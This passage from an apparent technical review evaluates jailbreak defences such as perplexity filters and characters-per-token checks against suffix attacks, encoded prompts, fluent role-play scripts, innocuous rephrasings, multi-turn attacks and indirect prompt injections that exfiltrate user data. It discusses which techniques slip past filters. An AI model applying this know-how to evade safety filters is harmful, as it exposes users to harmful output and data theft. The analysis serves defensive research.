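That criticism is fair, but the two teams also set their filters differently. Boreiko and colleagues let 99.9% of benign prompts through, while Jain and colleagues used stricter filters that flagged 6% to 9% of them, which leaves an attacker less room. When Boreiko and colleagues tightened the token-pair filter so that only 95% of real text passed, adapted PRS could hardly exceed a 25% success rate on Llama2-7b. A filter can therefore still hinder an adaptive attack if the operator accepts flagging about one ordinary text in 20.

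The token-pair filter is also unreliable outside English. The researchers translated their 300 harmful requests into 12 other languages, without any jailbreak around them. The filter rejected 69% of the requests in Finnish, 52% in Polish, 38% in French and 29% in German, compared with 0.3% of the English originals. The researchers describe the rates for most of the grammatically simpler languages as low, but few operators would accept a filter that rejects more than a third of plain French sentences. The filter rejected none of the Chinese or Korean requests, but the experiment did not test whether it would catch a suffix attached to them, so it doesn't show that the filter works in those languages.

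### When benign text is already odd

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) reports perplexity before and after an attack with BEAST, which builds a suffix from tokens to which a language model assigns high probability. Like most of the study, this measurement used classification tasks, such as deciding whether an email was spam. The attack succeeded if the suffix changed the model's classification. The results therefore show how noticeable BEAST suffixes are, but not how well they work as jailbreaks.

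The suffix raised the maximum perplexity over sliding 10-token windows in two of 21 examples. It raised the average in nine and lowered it in the other 12. Howe and colleagues add that both measures varied so much between texts that any threshold would produce many false alarms or many misses. They consider perplexity filtering potentially useful alongside other defences but impractical on its own.

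The result for the maximum needs careful interpretation because every text already contained a window with a perplexity of at least 300,000 before the attack. In 13 of the 21 examples, the maximum was the same 1.25 million, perhaps because the texts shared some wording. A suffix could therefore be quite odd without raising the maximum. Several examples also have identical starting values, so the 21 seem to come from about 13 different texts. Still, the data show that a windowed filter loses its power to detect suffixes in material that already contains very improbable stretches, because the threshold has to be high enough to let those stretches through.

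### Retests from 2026

More recent tests confirm that perplexity filters can stop many machine-generated attacks but also flag many benign prompts. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) compares several safeguards on Llama-3, Qwen-1.5 and Phi-3, against attacks that include GCG and AutoDAN. In some cases the perplexity filter stopped more attacks than the paper's own safeguard. But it classified only 88% of benign prompts correctly, the lowest share of any safeguard tested, while a guard model that checked the same prompts reached 98%. The filter's false positive rate of 12% is close to that of the 2023 filters on AlpacaEval.

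Alshaalan and Rodrigues got similar results in a test that used benign prompts with perplexity matched to that of fluent attacks. GCG supplied 200 of the 1,012 attack prompts, and four methods that mostly aim for more natural text supplied the rest. On LLaMA-2-7B, at the threshold with the best F1 score, between 34% and 45% of the prompts that windowed perplexity flagged were benign, depending on the window size. The matching made the test deliberately hard, since ordinary benign prompts would have lower perplexity on average. But half of the prompts were attacks, far more than on a real service, which reduced the share of flagged prompts that were benign.

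These researchers also checked where in the attack prompts the alarms occurred. The windowed filter often flagged a window that straddled the start of the suffix, so it showed only roughly where the suffix began. With 10-token windows, this happened in 36% of flagged prompts, and in another 24% the alarms lay entirely within the suffix. An operator who cut out the flagged text and answered the rest would therefore often remove part of the user's request too.

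Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, set a windowed filter to flag only 1% of 805 ordinary instructions. They then attacked Vicuna-7B with an automated search that combined fluent sentences and kept only prompts that passed the filter. The attack succeeded 74% of the time without any safeguard, and the filter did not measurably change that rate. A guard model lowered it to 3%, but let through 19% under a second kind of attack. The filter's result is to be expected with fluent text, and Pratap and colleagues likewise found that a perplexity filter never flagged their fluent jailbreaks.

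The target models in all these retests date from 2023 and 2024. A GPT-2 filter assigns the same probability to a given suffix whichever model the filter protects, but it is less certain that searches against newer models still produce such strange text. Boreiko and colleagues found that even unadapted PRS attacks used more common token pairs against Llama3.1-8b than against Llama2-7b. They suggest that Meta may have trained the newer model to resist gibberish. If so, an attacker who knows nothing about the filter may still end up with less conspicuous strings, because the strange ones no longer work.

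### Characters per token

As an alternative to perplexity, Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, propose measuring how odd a prompt's text is by dividing its number of characters by its number of tokens. Most current tokenisers build their vocabulary from strings that occur often, so a common word is usually one token, while an encoded word breaks into several short fragments. One passage of 613 characters came to 128 tokens in plain English, or 4.8 characters per token. With every letter shifted three places along the alphabet, it came to 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token.

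The measure costs almost nothing, because a model has to tokenise its input in any case. It targets a kind of jailbreak prompt that hides a harmful request in a code that the model can read but a safety filter may not recognise. Zychlinski and Kainan, who work at the software company JFrog, took nearly 20,000 English prompts and encoded each in five ways:

- shifting letters along the alphabet (a Caesar cipher)
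- replacing letters with similar-looking digits (leetspeak)
- writing the text backwards
- Base64, which turns data into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols
- binary digits

The researchers flagged any prompt that fell below a set number of characters per token, which ranged from 2.69 to 2.92 depending on the tokeniser. With the tokenisers of Qwen 3, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, this separated encoded from plain prompts with at least 99.1% accuracy for every encoding. Reversed text was slightly harder to detect than the other encodings. The researchers chose each threshold using the same prompts on which they measured accuracy, but fitting one number to about 120,000 prompts is unlikely to have inflated the results much. Perplexity from three small models separated the two groups clearly only when combined with characters per token.

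The method worked on prompts as short as about three tokens. Below that, the score depends too much on the length of individual words. "Hi" and "ok" are two characters long, so they can't score above 2, which is under all four thresholds. "I am ok" has seven characters, counting the spaces, and scores 2.3 if each word is one token, so even some three-token messages would trigger a false alarm. In longer English prompts, short and long words average out.

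When a long prompt contains only a little encoded text, the plain text around it raises the average number of characters per token. Zychlinski and Kainan suggest a sliding window for such cases and illustrate it with five-token windows on one example, but they give no detection or false positive rates for mixed prompts. The method is also weaker in languages such as Chinese and Arabic, where ordinary text has few characters per token. They therefore identify such text first, using GPT-2's tokeniser, which handles those scripts in a recognisably different way.

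The high accuracy is for telling encoded text from plain text, not harmful prompts from harmless ones. The encoded prompts came from general collections, and the study did not test whether a model would decode them and comply. The method would flag a programmer who pastes in a Base64 string to ask what it contains, just as it would an attacker, but it would miss a harmful request in everyday English. The study also did not include adversarial suffixes, which often mix whole words with fragments and punctuation, so their characters per token could fall on either side of the threshold.

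## Laboratory tests on fluent prompts

In laboratory tests, perplexity filters have caught few or no fluent jailbreaks. Most of the prompts in those tests were a paragraph or longer, so the results don't show how a filter handles fluent jailbreaks that are also short. The best evidence on short prompts comes from a study that didn't run a filter.

### An audit with public jailbreak prompts

Pratap and colleagues assembled 100 fluent jailbreaks, writing some themselves and taking the rest from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub, Discord and academic papers. Nobody had tuned the prompts to get past a filter. The team ran them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters and scored them with a perplexity filter at five cut-offs, which produced 3,000 records. The filter flagged no prompts at any cut-off, and the model gave a harmful answer in 346 of the records.

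| Model | Harmful answers without a filter, of 100 | Harmful answers with the filter, of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 | 56 | 260 (52%) |
| Phi-4 | 24 | 55 (11%) |
| Gemma 4 | 0 | 25 (5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 6 (1.2%) |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0 | 0 |

The counts in the last column are calculated from the percentages in the paper. Granite produced three quarters of the 346 harmful answers, so the total depends heavily on which models the team included. The four models that refused every prompt needed no filter, but Granite still had an attack success rate of 28% with the best of the five defences the team tried on it. For these prompts, an operator using Granite would have prevented more harmful answers by switching to one of those four models than by adding any of the five defences.

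The filter can't have caused all the differences between the two columns. It only blocks prompts, so it can't make Gemma answer prompts that the model would otherwise refuse. Pratap and colleagues nevertheless count Gemma's rise from 0% to 5% as a case where a defence made a model less safe. The rise more likely occurred because the model answered differently on another run, or because the automated judge labelled similar answers differently. The fall on Phi-4, from 24% to 11%, may have the same cause.

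### How much the zero detections show

The 3,000 records contain only 100 different prompts. The paper describes perplexity as a score from a reference model. If it used only one such model, the filter gave each prompt the same result for all six targets. A prompt below the lowest cut-off is also below the other four. The result would then be zero detections in 100 prompts. A 95% Wilson interval, the method Pratap and colleagues use for their own percentages, would allow a true detection rate of up to 3.7%. Treating all 3,000 records as independent would lower that limit to 0.13%. Both limits are low, but 3.7% is fairer because the records repeat the same 100 prompts.

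More seriously, the paper doesn't make clear what the filter measured. The cut-offs were 2, 3, 5, 7 and 10. If these were plain perplexities, they would be low enough to flag most English prose. The paper calls the filter a "token-ratio detector" with a sliding window of 10 tokens, but doesn't define the ratio.

If the ratio compared each window's perplexity with a typical value, the filter should have flagged prompts constantly. In the invented prose from the earlier table on short prompts, where the penalties have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 3, nearly a quarter of all 10-token windows would have at least twice the typical perplexity, and a prompt of several hundred tokens would almost certainly contain such a window. It would be much less surprising that the filter flagged nothing if the ratio concerned the whole prompt, because an average over many tokens varies little. Running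 the same filter on a few GCG suffixes would have shown whether it could detect anything, but the paper reports no such check.

Pratap and colleagues conclude that fluent jailbreaks have lower perplexity than the average benign prompt, and that no threshold could therefore catch them without rejecting most ordinary traffic. This may be right, but their experiment doesn't establish it, because they report neither the perplexities of their prompts nor any benign prompts for comparison. A safer conclusion is that fluent jailbreaks overlap in perplexity with ordinary prompts, as the human-written jailbreaks in Alon and Kamfonas's data did.

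In 803 of the audit's records, or 27%, a "token-ratio heuristic" filtered the prompt although the perplexity check had not flagged it. The paper describes this rule in a single sentence. If the rule blocked those prompts, a surface signal stopped more than a quarter of the fluent jailbreaks, which is hard to reconcile with the headline result of zero detections. The rule's verdicts also seem to have varied between the six target models, since 803 isn't a multiple of six, perhaps because the rule used each model's own tokeniser. The audit included no benign prompts, so we can't tell whether the rule would also have filtered a quarter of ordinary traffic.

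The prompts were also long, averaging about 400 tokens. That figure follows from another defence, for which the team deleted the last 10%, 30% or 50% of each prompt, removing an average of 39.6, 118 and 198 tokens respectively. The one example that the paper prints in full has more than 500 words.

A check that included length might have detected some of these prompts. At 4.8 characters per token, the figure Zychlinski and Kainan found for a plain English passage, 400 tokens come to about 1,900 characters. If NVIDIA's length-to-perplexity rule counts characters, it would flag a prompt of that size whenever its perplexity was below about 21, which is normal for fluent text. If the rule counts tokens, the perplexity would have to be below 4.5, which is much less likely. Pratap and colleagues tested neither this rule nor Alon and Kamfonas's classifier, which also uses both length and perplexity.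 That classifier missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks in its own test set, so there is little reason to expect that it would have done better on these prompts.

### One filter against readable and unreadable attacks

Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* provides a stronger comparison because it tests the same kind of perplexity filter against both readable and unreadable attacks. The attacks were indirect prompt injections, in which a third party hides instructions in material that the model will read for the user, such as an email. Jailbreaks, by contrast, come from the user.

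In these tests, the hidden text tried to make Gemini send the user's private information, such as a passport number, to the attacker. Sending information is a normal task for an assistant, so a model may follow the hidden instruction even if it would never write anything harmful. The success rates below therefore don't show how often jailbreaks work. The detection rates are more relevant, because a perplexity filter scores text the same way regardless of what it requests. Detection was also easier here than in a long chat, because the filter scored only the retrieved material, so the rest of the conversation couldn't dilute the score.

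Of the three attacks, Beam Search ended its instructions with random tokens, while Actor-Critic and TAP used natural language throughout. In tests on Gemini 1.5, the researchers set the filter to flag 1% of harmless emails and counted how many attack texts it caught.

| Attack | Caught on Gemini 1.5 Flash | Caught on Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Search (ends in random tokens) | 75% | 68.75% |
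| Actor-Critic (readable) | 0% | 0% |
| TAP (readable) | 0% | 0% |

The number of attack texts was probably small, since 68.75% is exactly 11 out of 16, but chance alone is unlikely to produce a gap that wide on both models. Unlike the audit, this test also shows that the filter worked, because it caught most of the unreadable texts at the same setting where it missed all the readable ones.

For Gemini 2.0, the researchers instead reported the result for the most successful attack text. They tried each text on 500 test conversations and counted how often it extracted the passport number without triggering the filter.

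| Attack | No filter | Filter, attack made without it | Filter, attack adapted to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search (ends in random tokens) | 98.6% | 97.8% | 68.0% |
| Actor-Critic (readable) | 96.8% | 65.4% | 75.0% |
| TAP (readable) | 100% | 99.8% | 62.4% |

The filter hardly affected Beam Search here, although it caught about 70% of Beam Search's texts on Gemini 1.5. The two results use different measures, which could explain the difference. The filter scores only the attack text, so its result for a given text is the same in every conversation. Suppose an attacker has 16 texts and the filter catches 12. If one of the other four works 98% of the time, the best success rate is still 98%. A filter that catches three quarters of the attack texts may therefore give almost no protection against someone who can find out which ones get through. The same reasoning applies to jailbreaks whenever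 the attacker can try again.

The drop for Actor-Critic is harder to explain. The researchers expected the filter to be useful only against Beam Search, but the best readable Actor-Critic text succeeded only 65.4% of the time with the filter on. The strongest text may have contained something that scored above the threshold, such as a line of code, or the two columns may draw on different sets of texts.

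Adapting the attack to the filter helped Actor-Critic but made TAP and Beam Search less successful. The researchers suspect that the filter gave the automated search a poor signal but did not make Gemini any safer from a good attack. An attacker can also use texts made without the filter, so the higher of the two success rates against the filter is the one that matters for safety. For TAP and Beam Search, that rate is within one percentage point of the rate with no filter.

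These attack texts weren't short either. The readable examples in the appendix are each a paragraph or longer.

### Short, ordinary questions

*Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* (Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues, 2024) tested prompts that were both short and fluent. The team took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and used language models to produce about 1,000 ordinary-sounding questions related to each request. The questions had no role-play, personas or strange strings, and the team did not tune them against the models under test. The questions that worked as jailbreaks averaged 101 characters, compared with 86 for the original requests.

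Some of these questions are so thinly disguised that they barely count as jailbreak prompts. Under OpenAI's definition, many would probably be directly harmful requests.

| Model | Original requests answered | Requests with at least one successful question | Requests with at least 10 | Successful questions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 89% | 68% | 36 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 91% | 50% | 19 |
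| Qwen2.5 72B | 0% | 89% | 68% | 45 |
| GPT-3.5 | 29% | 99% | 89% | 123 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 11% | 96% | 76% | 71 |
| Mistral 7B | 35% | 97% | 79% | 95 |

The study counts an attack on a request as successful if any of the request's 1,000 questions gets a harmful answer. By that count, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded for 89% of the requests, but only 3.6% of the individual questions got a harmful answer. The 89% figure is relevant to a determined person who can keep asking, and the 3.6% figure to the risk from any single message.

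None of the 1,000 questions worked on GPT-4o for 11% of the requests, while at least 100 worked for another 8%.

Counting a request as a success as soon as one question works also makes the result sensitive to mistakes by the automated judge. If the judge wrongly marked a random 0.3% of safe answers as harmful, about 95% of requests would show at least one success even if the model never gave a harmful answer. On 300 human-labelled examples, the judge wrongly marked 10.5% of the safe answers as harmful and missed 23% of the harmful ones.

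The judge must have done much better than that in this study, because it marked only 36 in 1,000 of GPT-4o's answers as harmful in total. The team also put each original request to GPT-4o 100 times, with some randomness in the replies, and the judge found a harmful answer for only 3% of the requests. So it rarely mistakes a plain refusal for harm. But ordinary-sounding questions are more likely to get informative answers on sensitive subjects, and these are harder to judge. The column for at least 10 successes is less affected by this problem, and it still shows the attack succeeding on half to two thirds of the requests for the three models that refused every original request.

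In another test, Addepalli and colleagues put each question to the model four times and counted it as successful only if at least three answers were harmful. At least one question succeeded for 82% of requests on a January 2024 version of GPT-4 and for 93% on GPT-3.5. The GPT-3.5 figure fell to 88% when all four answers had to be harmful. Repeating the questions keeps a single chance answer from counting as a success, but it doesn't correct for a judge that makes the same mistake every time.

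The judge compared each answer with the new question, not the original request, and some of the new questions ask for much less. A harmful answer to one of these may give the user only part of what they originally wanted. The team also looked at how success changed with the similarity in meaning between the new question and the original request, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Among questions that scored at least 0.7, the success rate on GPT-3.5 was still close to 80%.

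All six models in the table date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current systems. Addepalli and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 refused all the original requests because these public requests were in their training data. The same could be true of the four models in Pratap and colleagues' audit that refused 100 public jailbreak prompts. If so, their perfect scores don't show that they would refuse new wording.

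### What a filter would have made of these questions

Addepalli and colleagues measured length and improbability for several kinds of prompt, but they did not run a length or perplexity filter, so there is no detection rate for the short questions. For each prompt, they used Gemma 2 9B to find the least probable stretch of five words. The table gives the average log-probability of that stretch, where values closer to zero mean more predictable text.

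| Prompt | Average characters | Log-probability of least probable five words |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | 86 | −48 |
| Short, ordinary question | 101 | −55 |
| PAIR | 502 | −58 |
| AdvPrompter | 200 | −106 |
| GCG | 193 | −145 |
| PRS | 2,182 | −368 |

By this measure, the short questions are nearly as ordinary as the original requests and far more ordinary than the suffix attacks. PAIR prompts score close to the short questions despite being five times as long. Length may explain part of the gap, because a longer prompt has more five-word stretches.

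NVIDIA's two checks would almost certainly not flag the average short question, which has 101 characters, or about 18 words. The first check flags prompts with a length-to-perplexity ratio above 89.79. A 101-character prompt would exceed that only if its perplexity were below 1.13, barely above the minimum of 1. The second check, which looks at the beginning and end of a prompt, only examines strings of more than 20 words.

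Jain and colleagues set their threshold at the level of the most improbable request in a group of plain harmful ones. A threshold set this way would probably let the average question through too. But averages don't show the extremes, and a filter might well catch a few of the 1,000 questions because they contain a rare name or technical term.

One defence that the team did test targets odd wording by removing every word that isn't in a dictionary before the prompt reaches the model. On GPT-3.5, this cut GCG's success rate from 47% to 9%, but the short questions' rate only from 95% to 88%. It also cut PAIR's rate from 71% to 18%, which is surprising because PAIR uses ordinary sentences. The way successes were counted may partly explain these results. A request still counts as a success if any one of about 1,000 short questions survives the defence, so the comparison favours the short questions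 unless the other attacks also supplied hundreds of prompts per request.

### Whether shortness itself helps

None of these three studies varied the length of a fluent prompt while keeping everything else the same. Jain and colleagues varied length only for a machine-generated string that they added to a request.

GPT-4o refused all the original requests, which averaged 86 characters, but gave harmful answers to 3.6% of the short questions. The successful questions were only slightly longer than the original requests, so the difference must come mostly from what the prompts said and how they said it. A separate set of plain paraphrases succeeded 2.2% of the time. These results don't show whether a 50-character question would succeed more or less often than a 200-character one.

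Comparing different attacks doesn't settle the matter either. On GPT-3.5, without any defence, the success rates were 93% for PRS, 71% for PAIR, 47% for GCG and 95% for the short questions. The longest and shortest prompts did best, but the attacks also differ in almost everything besides length, possibly including the number of attempts each had.

In their audit, Pratap and colleagues tested a defence called Erase-and-Check, which deletes tokens from the end of a prompt and has a safety filter inspect each shortened version. The attack success rate was 13.16% whether the defence deleted up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt, and the researchers conclude that the attack didn't depend on any single stretch of the text. As the paper describes the method, the shortened versions go to the safety filter, not to the model that answers, so the experiment doesn't show how the model would have responded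 to a shorter prompt.

A proper test would need to use several versions of the same request at different lengths and record whether the filter flagged each one and whether the model gave a harmful answer. Recording only one of these can mislead, because the prompts that pass a filter most easily may not be the ones that get harmful answers most often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter passes every short question and half of all long role-plays, and that the model gives harmful answers to 4% of the short questions and 24% of the role-plays that reach it. Out of 100 attempts of each kind, the short questions would get four harmful answers and the role-plays 12.

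Splitting a request over several turns is another way to keep each message short. Pratap and colleagues ran 6,000 four-turn conversations, and 42% ended in a harmful answer. DeepSeek-R1, which had refused all 100 single prompts, gave a harmful answer in 76% of its conversations, while OLMo did so in 5%. The paper doesn't give the length of the messages. The team also tested each model on 1,000 conversations but only 100 single prompts, so part of the difference between the two tests may come from the requests themselves.

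The team checked these conversations with a monitor rather than the perplexity filter. It scored the conversation after every turn, by looking for keywords in half the cases and by asking a language model in the other half. The results pool the two halves, so they don't show how well keywords did alone. The monitor raised an alarm in 12% of the conversations that ended in a harmful answer and in 15% of the others. Pratap and colleagues call the alarms in the second group false positives, but those conversations appear to have been failed attacks. If the goal is to find malicious users, those alarms would be correct, and the monitor would have detected about 14% of all attacks. Its false positive rate would then be unknown, because the test seems to have included no benign conversations.

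## Length and wording of jailbreak attempts in real conversations

Researchers chose the prompts for the laboratory tests, so those tests don't show what people type in real conversations. Two large studies examined prompts from real users. In one, researchers collected jailbreak prompts that people had shared online in 2023, and these were long. In the other, researchers analysed logged conversations, where jailbreak attempts were only slightly longer than ordinary messages and about as predictable. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers identified jailbreak attempts.

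### Scripts shared online in 2023

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts, posted between December 2022 and December 2023, from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. They counted 1,405 as jailbreaks, mostly because users had tagged them that way or posted them somewhere devoted to jailbreaking.

The jailbreak prompts averaged 555 tokens, 1.5 times the average of about 370 for the other prompts. Even 370 tokens is long for an everyday chat message. Nearly 90% of the non-jailbreak prompts came from AIPRM and FlowGPT, two websites where people publish prompts for others to reuse. The study therefore mostly compared shared jailbreak prompts with other shared prompts, and these jailbreaks are probably more than 1.5 times as long as ordinary chat messages.

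The jailbreaks also varied a lot in length. When Shen and colleagues grouped prompts with similar wording, the 11 largest groups had average lengths between 328 and 1,122 tokens. The oldest and most widespread group, in which prompts told ChatGPT to play a character that ignores the rules, averaged 426 tokens. A later group that combined several techniques averaged 934.

Jailbreak prompts grew longer over the year, with peaks in June, September and November 2023. OpenAI updated ChatGPT in each of those months, so people may have lengthened their scripts to get past new safeguards, though three matching months are weak evidence. The average could also have risen without anyone lengthening an existing script, because the mix of sources changed at the same time. Discord and Reddit supplied most of the jailbreak prompts until August, and websites supplied more than 75% from September. The two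 newest large groups of prompts appeared only on FlowGPT and averaged 588 and 1,050 tokens.

These scripts are now mainly of historical interest. About 90% of the jailbreak prompts on FlowGPT targeted GPT-3.5. When the team tested the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released on 6 November 2023, about 71% of the scripts succeeded in less than 10% of attempts. Changing 10% of the words in the most effective scripts raised their success rate from 48% to 86%. Such changes barely affect a prompt's length, so the new version's safeguard seems to have detected particular texts rather than long prompts.

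### Two million logged conversations

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) starts with 2,224,629 conversations from six public datasets. Nearly 90% came from LMSYS and WildChat, two collections of chats between members of the public and various models. The other datasets included conversations that users chose to share and records of two red-teaming events at the DEF CON hacker conference, where people deliberately attacked systems to find their weaknesses.

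The researchers used automated toxicity scores to label each conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user's and the assistant's text scored as toxic, an unsuccessful one if only the user's text did, and normal otherwise. This gave 36,288 successful and 73,941 unsuccessful jailbreaks, together about 5% of all conversations. The researchers then sampled up to 10,000 conversations of each type from each dataset, 103,981 in total. This cap gives small datasets much more weight in the results than sampling in proportion to size would.

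They compared the three types of conversation on 12 measures of complexity, for 36 comparisons in total. In 33 of these, the difference was below the level they had set as negligible. The other three were all between successful jailbreaks and normal conversations.

| Measure of the user's messages | Cliff's delta, successful against normal |
|---|---|
| Length in words | 0.20 |
| Type-token ratio (distinct words divided by all words) | −0.18 |
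| Compression ratio | −0.16 |
| Log-likelihood | between −0.15 and 0.15 |

Message length may explain all three of these differences. Longer messages repeat more words, which lowers the type-token ratio, and Creo and colleagues found that the compression measure also falls with length. Unsuccessful attempts differed negligibly in length from normal messages.

Log-likelihood is the closest of the 12 measures to perplexity. The researchers used a small Google model, Gemma-3-1B, to compute the mean negative log-likelihood of each message. If they averaged per token, perplexity would rank the messages in the same order and give the same Cliff's delta, which depends only on that order. Whole-message perplexity would then separate these groups hardly better than chance.

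This finding is consistent with the laboratory results on adversarial suffixes. If one attempt in 100 contained such a suffix and the rest resembled normal messages, the delta would be only about 0.01, even if perplexity identified every suffix. The study suggests that suffixes are rare in these conversations, but it doesn't show that a filter would miss them. It also didn't measure windowed perplexity.

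### What a Cliff's delta of 0.20 means

Cliff's delta compares every member of one group with every member of another. For length, it is

δ = P(attempt is longer) − P(attempt is shorter)

where each probability refers to a randomly drawn successful attempt and a randomly drawn normal message. The value is 1 if every attempt is longer than every normal message, −1 if every attempt is shorter, and 0 if neither group tends to be longer.

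Suppose two attempts have 9 and 30 words, and five normal messages have 4, 8, 12, 20 and 50 words. The nine-word attempt is longer than two of the normal messages, and the 30-word attempt is longer than four. The attempt is longer in six of the ten possible pairs and shorter in four, so delta is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20.

If there are no ties, the probability that a randomly drawn successful attempt is longer than a randomly drawn normal message is (1 + δ)/2. A δ of 0.20 therefore means that the attempt is longer about 60% of the time, against 50% by chance. This probability is also the AUROC of a detector that uses only length. For log-likelihood, the limits of −0.15 and 0.15 correspond to 42.5% and 57.5%.

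An AUROC of 0.60 alone doesn't show what share of attempts a filter would catch at a particular threshold. If the logarithms of the lengths follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a length threshold that flags 5% of normal messages would catch about 10% of successful attempts, and one that flags 1% would catch about 2.5%.

But the same delta could come from a different pattern. If one successful attempt in five were a script longer than any normal message, and the other four matched normal messages in length, the chance that a random successful attempt is longer than a random normal message would be 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Delta would again be 0.20, but a length threshold could catch 20% of the successful attempts without any false alarms. To tell the two patterns apart, an operator would need the share of messages above each length in both groups, and would also have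 to recheck the threshold if benign prompts grew longer.

### Why the two studies differ

Messages in one group can average 1.5 times as long as those in another and still be longer in only about 60% of random pairs. Under the bell-curve assumption, this happens if one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of three in length. Message lengths may well vary that much, since a chatbot receives both one-word replies and pasted documents.

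The larger disagreement is over what a typical jailbreak attempt looks like, and the answer depends most on how the prompts were collected. People post prompts on forums because others might reuse them. A reusable script needs space to set up a persona or a list of rules that works with many different requests. People have little reason to post a one-line question that got a single harmful answer. Forum collections therefore favour long prompts, even if most attempts are short.

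A forum collection also doesn't show how often people use each script. Someone may paste a 900-token script and then ask ten short questions in the same conversation. The collection contains only the script, while a conversation log contains all 11 messages.

User tags are also an imperfect way to identify jailbreaks. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) relabelled the same forum prompts and found that many were long role-plays written to get sexually explicit content and couldn't be reused for other requests. These role-plays may account for some of the length in the 2023 figures.

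Logs include the one-off requests that forums leave out, but Creo and colleagues identified jailbreaks by toxic language rather than by the user's intent. Under this method, swearing at a chatbot and getting a rude reply counts as a successful jailbreak, while politely asking for dangerous instructions and getting them in neutral technical prose may count as a normal conversation. Many of the cases labelled as jailbreaks may therefore not be jailbreaks in the usual sense, and the normal group probably includes some real ones.

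Such errors make the two groups look more alike. If only a quarter of the labelled successes were real jailbreaks and the rest resembled normal messages, a delta of 0.80 for the real ones would shrink to 0.20 for the whole group. A share that low is plausible. Piet and colleagues checked 1,200 WildChat prompts that had drawn toxic output from a model and found only 54 jailbreaks, or 4.5%. They were mainly interested in reusable scripts, so a broader definition would have given a higher figure.

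The unit of measurement may have a similar effect. Creo and colleagues labelled whole conversations but measured the complexity of each of the more than 250,000 user messages separately. A long script followed by several short questions would therefore add one long message and several short ones to the jailbreak group.

In their comparison of datasets, the largest differences were between the two DEF CON events, which drew on the same community in successive years. The delta for conversation length was −0.45, more than twice the size of the difference in message length between successful jailbreaks and normal conversations. How the organisers ran each event, such as the tasks they set or the time they allowed, probably affected length more than jailbreaking did.

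The complexity of users' messages in WildChat stayed about the same over time, whereas the forum scripts grew longer during 2023. Both can be true if a small group of enthusiasts kept extending their scripts while most people wrote as before. Creo and colleagues conclude that human ingenuity limits how complex jailbreaks can become. Their labels are too rough to support such a general claim, but the data are evidence against the idea that ordinary users' attempts became steadily more elaborate.

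### Contests and exercises since 2025

More recent evidence comes mostly from red-teaming exercises, whose rules influence what people submit. In a contest described in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a successful entrant scored 5,000 points minus the number of tokens used. The entrants defeated every challenge even though this scoring rewarded short prompts.

According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic gives red-teamers eight harmful questions and asks for a strategy that works on all of them, which favours reusable scripts, as forums do. In an earlier exercise, reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), one of the two most successful strategies was to rephrase a harmful question so that it sounded innocent, which needn't make it long or odd. The other was "length exploitation", which refers to long answers rather than long prompts. Long answers tended to score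 well under the grading scheme.

Expert attackers may also use stranger text than ordinary users do. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) assembled 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers who had attacked deployed safeguards. Nineteen used ciphers to disguise the text. A characters-per-token check can detect encoded text, so it may be more useful against these experts than against the public. But the researchers chose the 28 to cover a range of techniques, so the share of ciphers doesn't show how common they are in practice.

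*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the largest of these contests, in which nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. One of the most common styles imitated the system messages that operators use to instruct a model. Such text can be readable and still look unlike anything an ordinary user would type. The organisers later selected 4,700 successful attacks for a benchmark, about one for every 380 attempts. Measuring prompt length in that benchmark would therefore show the length of these selected attacks, not of typical attempts.

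The wording of the instructions given to attackers can also change the results. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods, then simulated attacks with a language model as the attacker, varying only the instructions. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions contained examples and less often when they defined the harm. Short and long instructions both did better than medium ones, but this finding is about the length of the instructions, not of the resulting jailbreak prompts.

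In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 non-experts in South Korea, most of them using ChatGPT, spent up to 45 minutes trying to get commercial chatbots to make stereotyped remarks about graduates of regional universities. They made 82 attempts, averaging 6.7 turns per attempt and 16.9 words per prompt, and rated 52 of the attempts as successful. Role-play was the most common approach, so such attempts don't always use a script of several hundred words.

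A prompt of average length in this study would be too short for NVIDIA's check on the beginning and end of a prompt. The prompts would probably have more words in English, because Korean attaches particles to nouns where English uses separate words. The harm was also mild. A model that will voice a snobbish character's opinions after a short set-up may still refuse to give weapon instructions, so people who want such instructions may need longer prompts.

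Students in an Italian exercise also spread their attempts over several messages. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) had 48 master's students attack Minerva-7B, a small open model. The students produced 1,364 conversations with an average of 2.95 adversarial prompts each, and role-play was again among the most popular techniques. Because the target was a small model, the exercise provides little evidence of what people need to write to get past a leading commercial system's safeguards.

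### Attempts that nobody labelled

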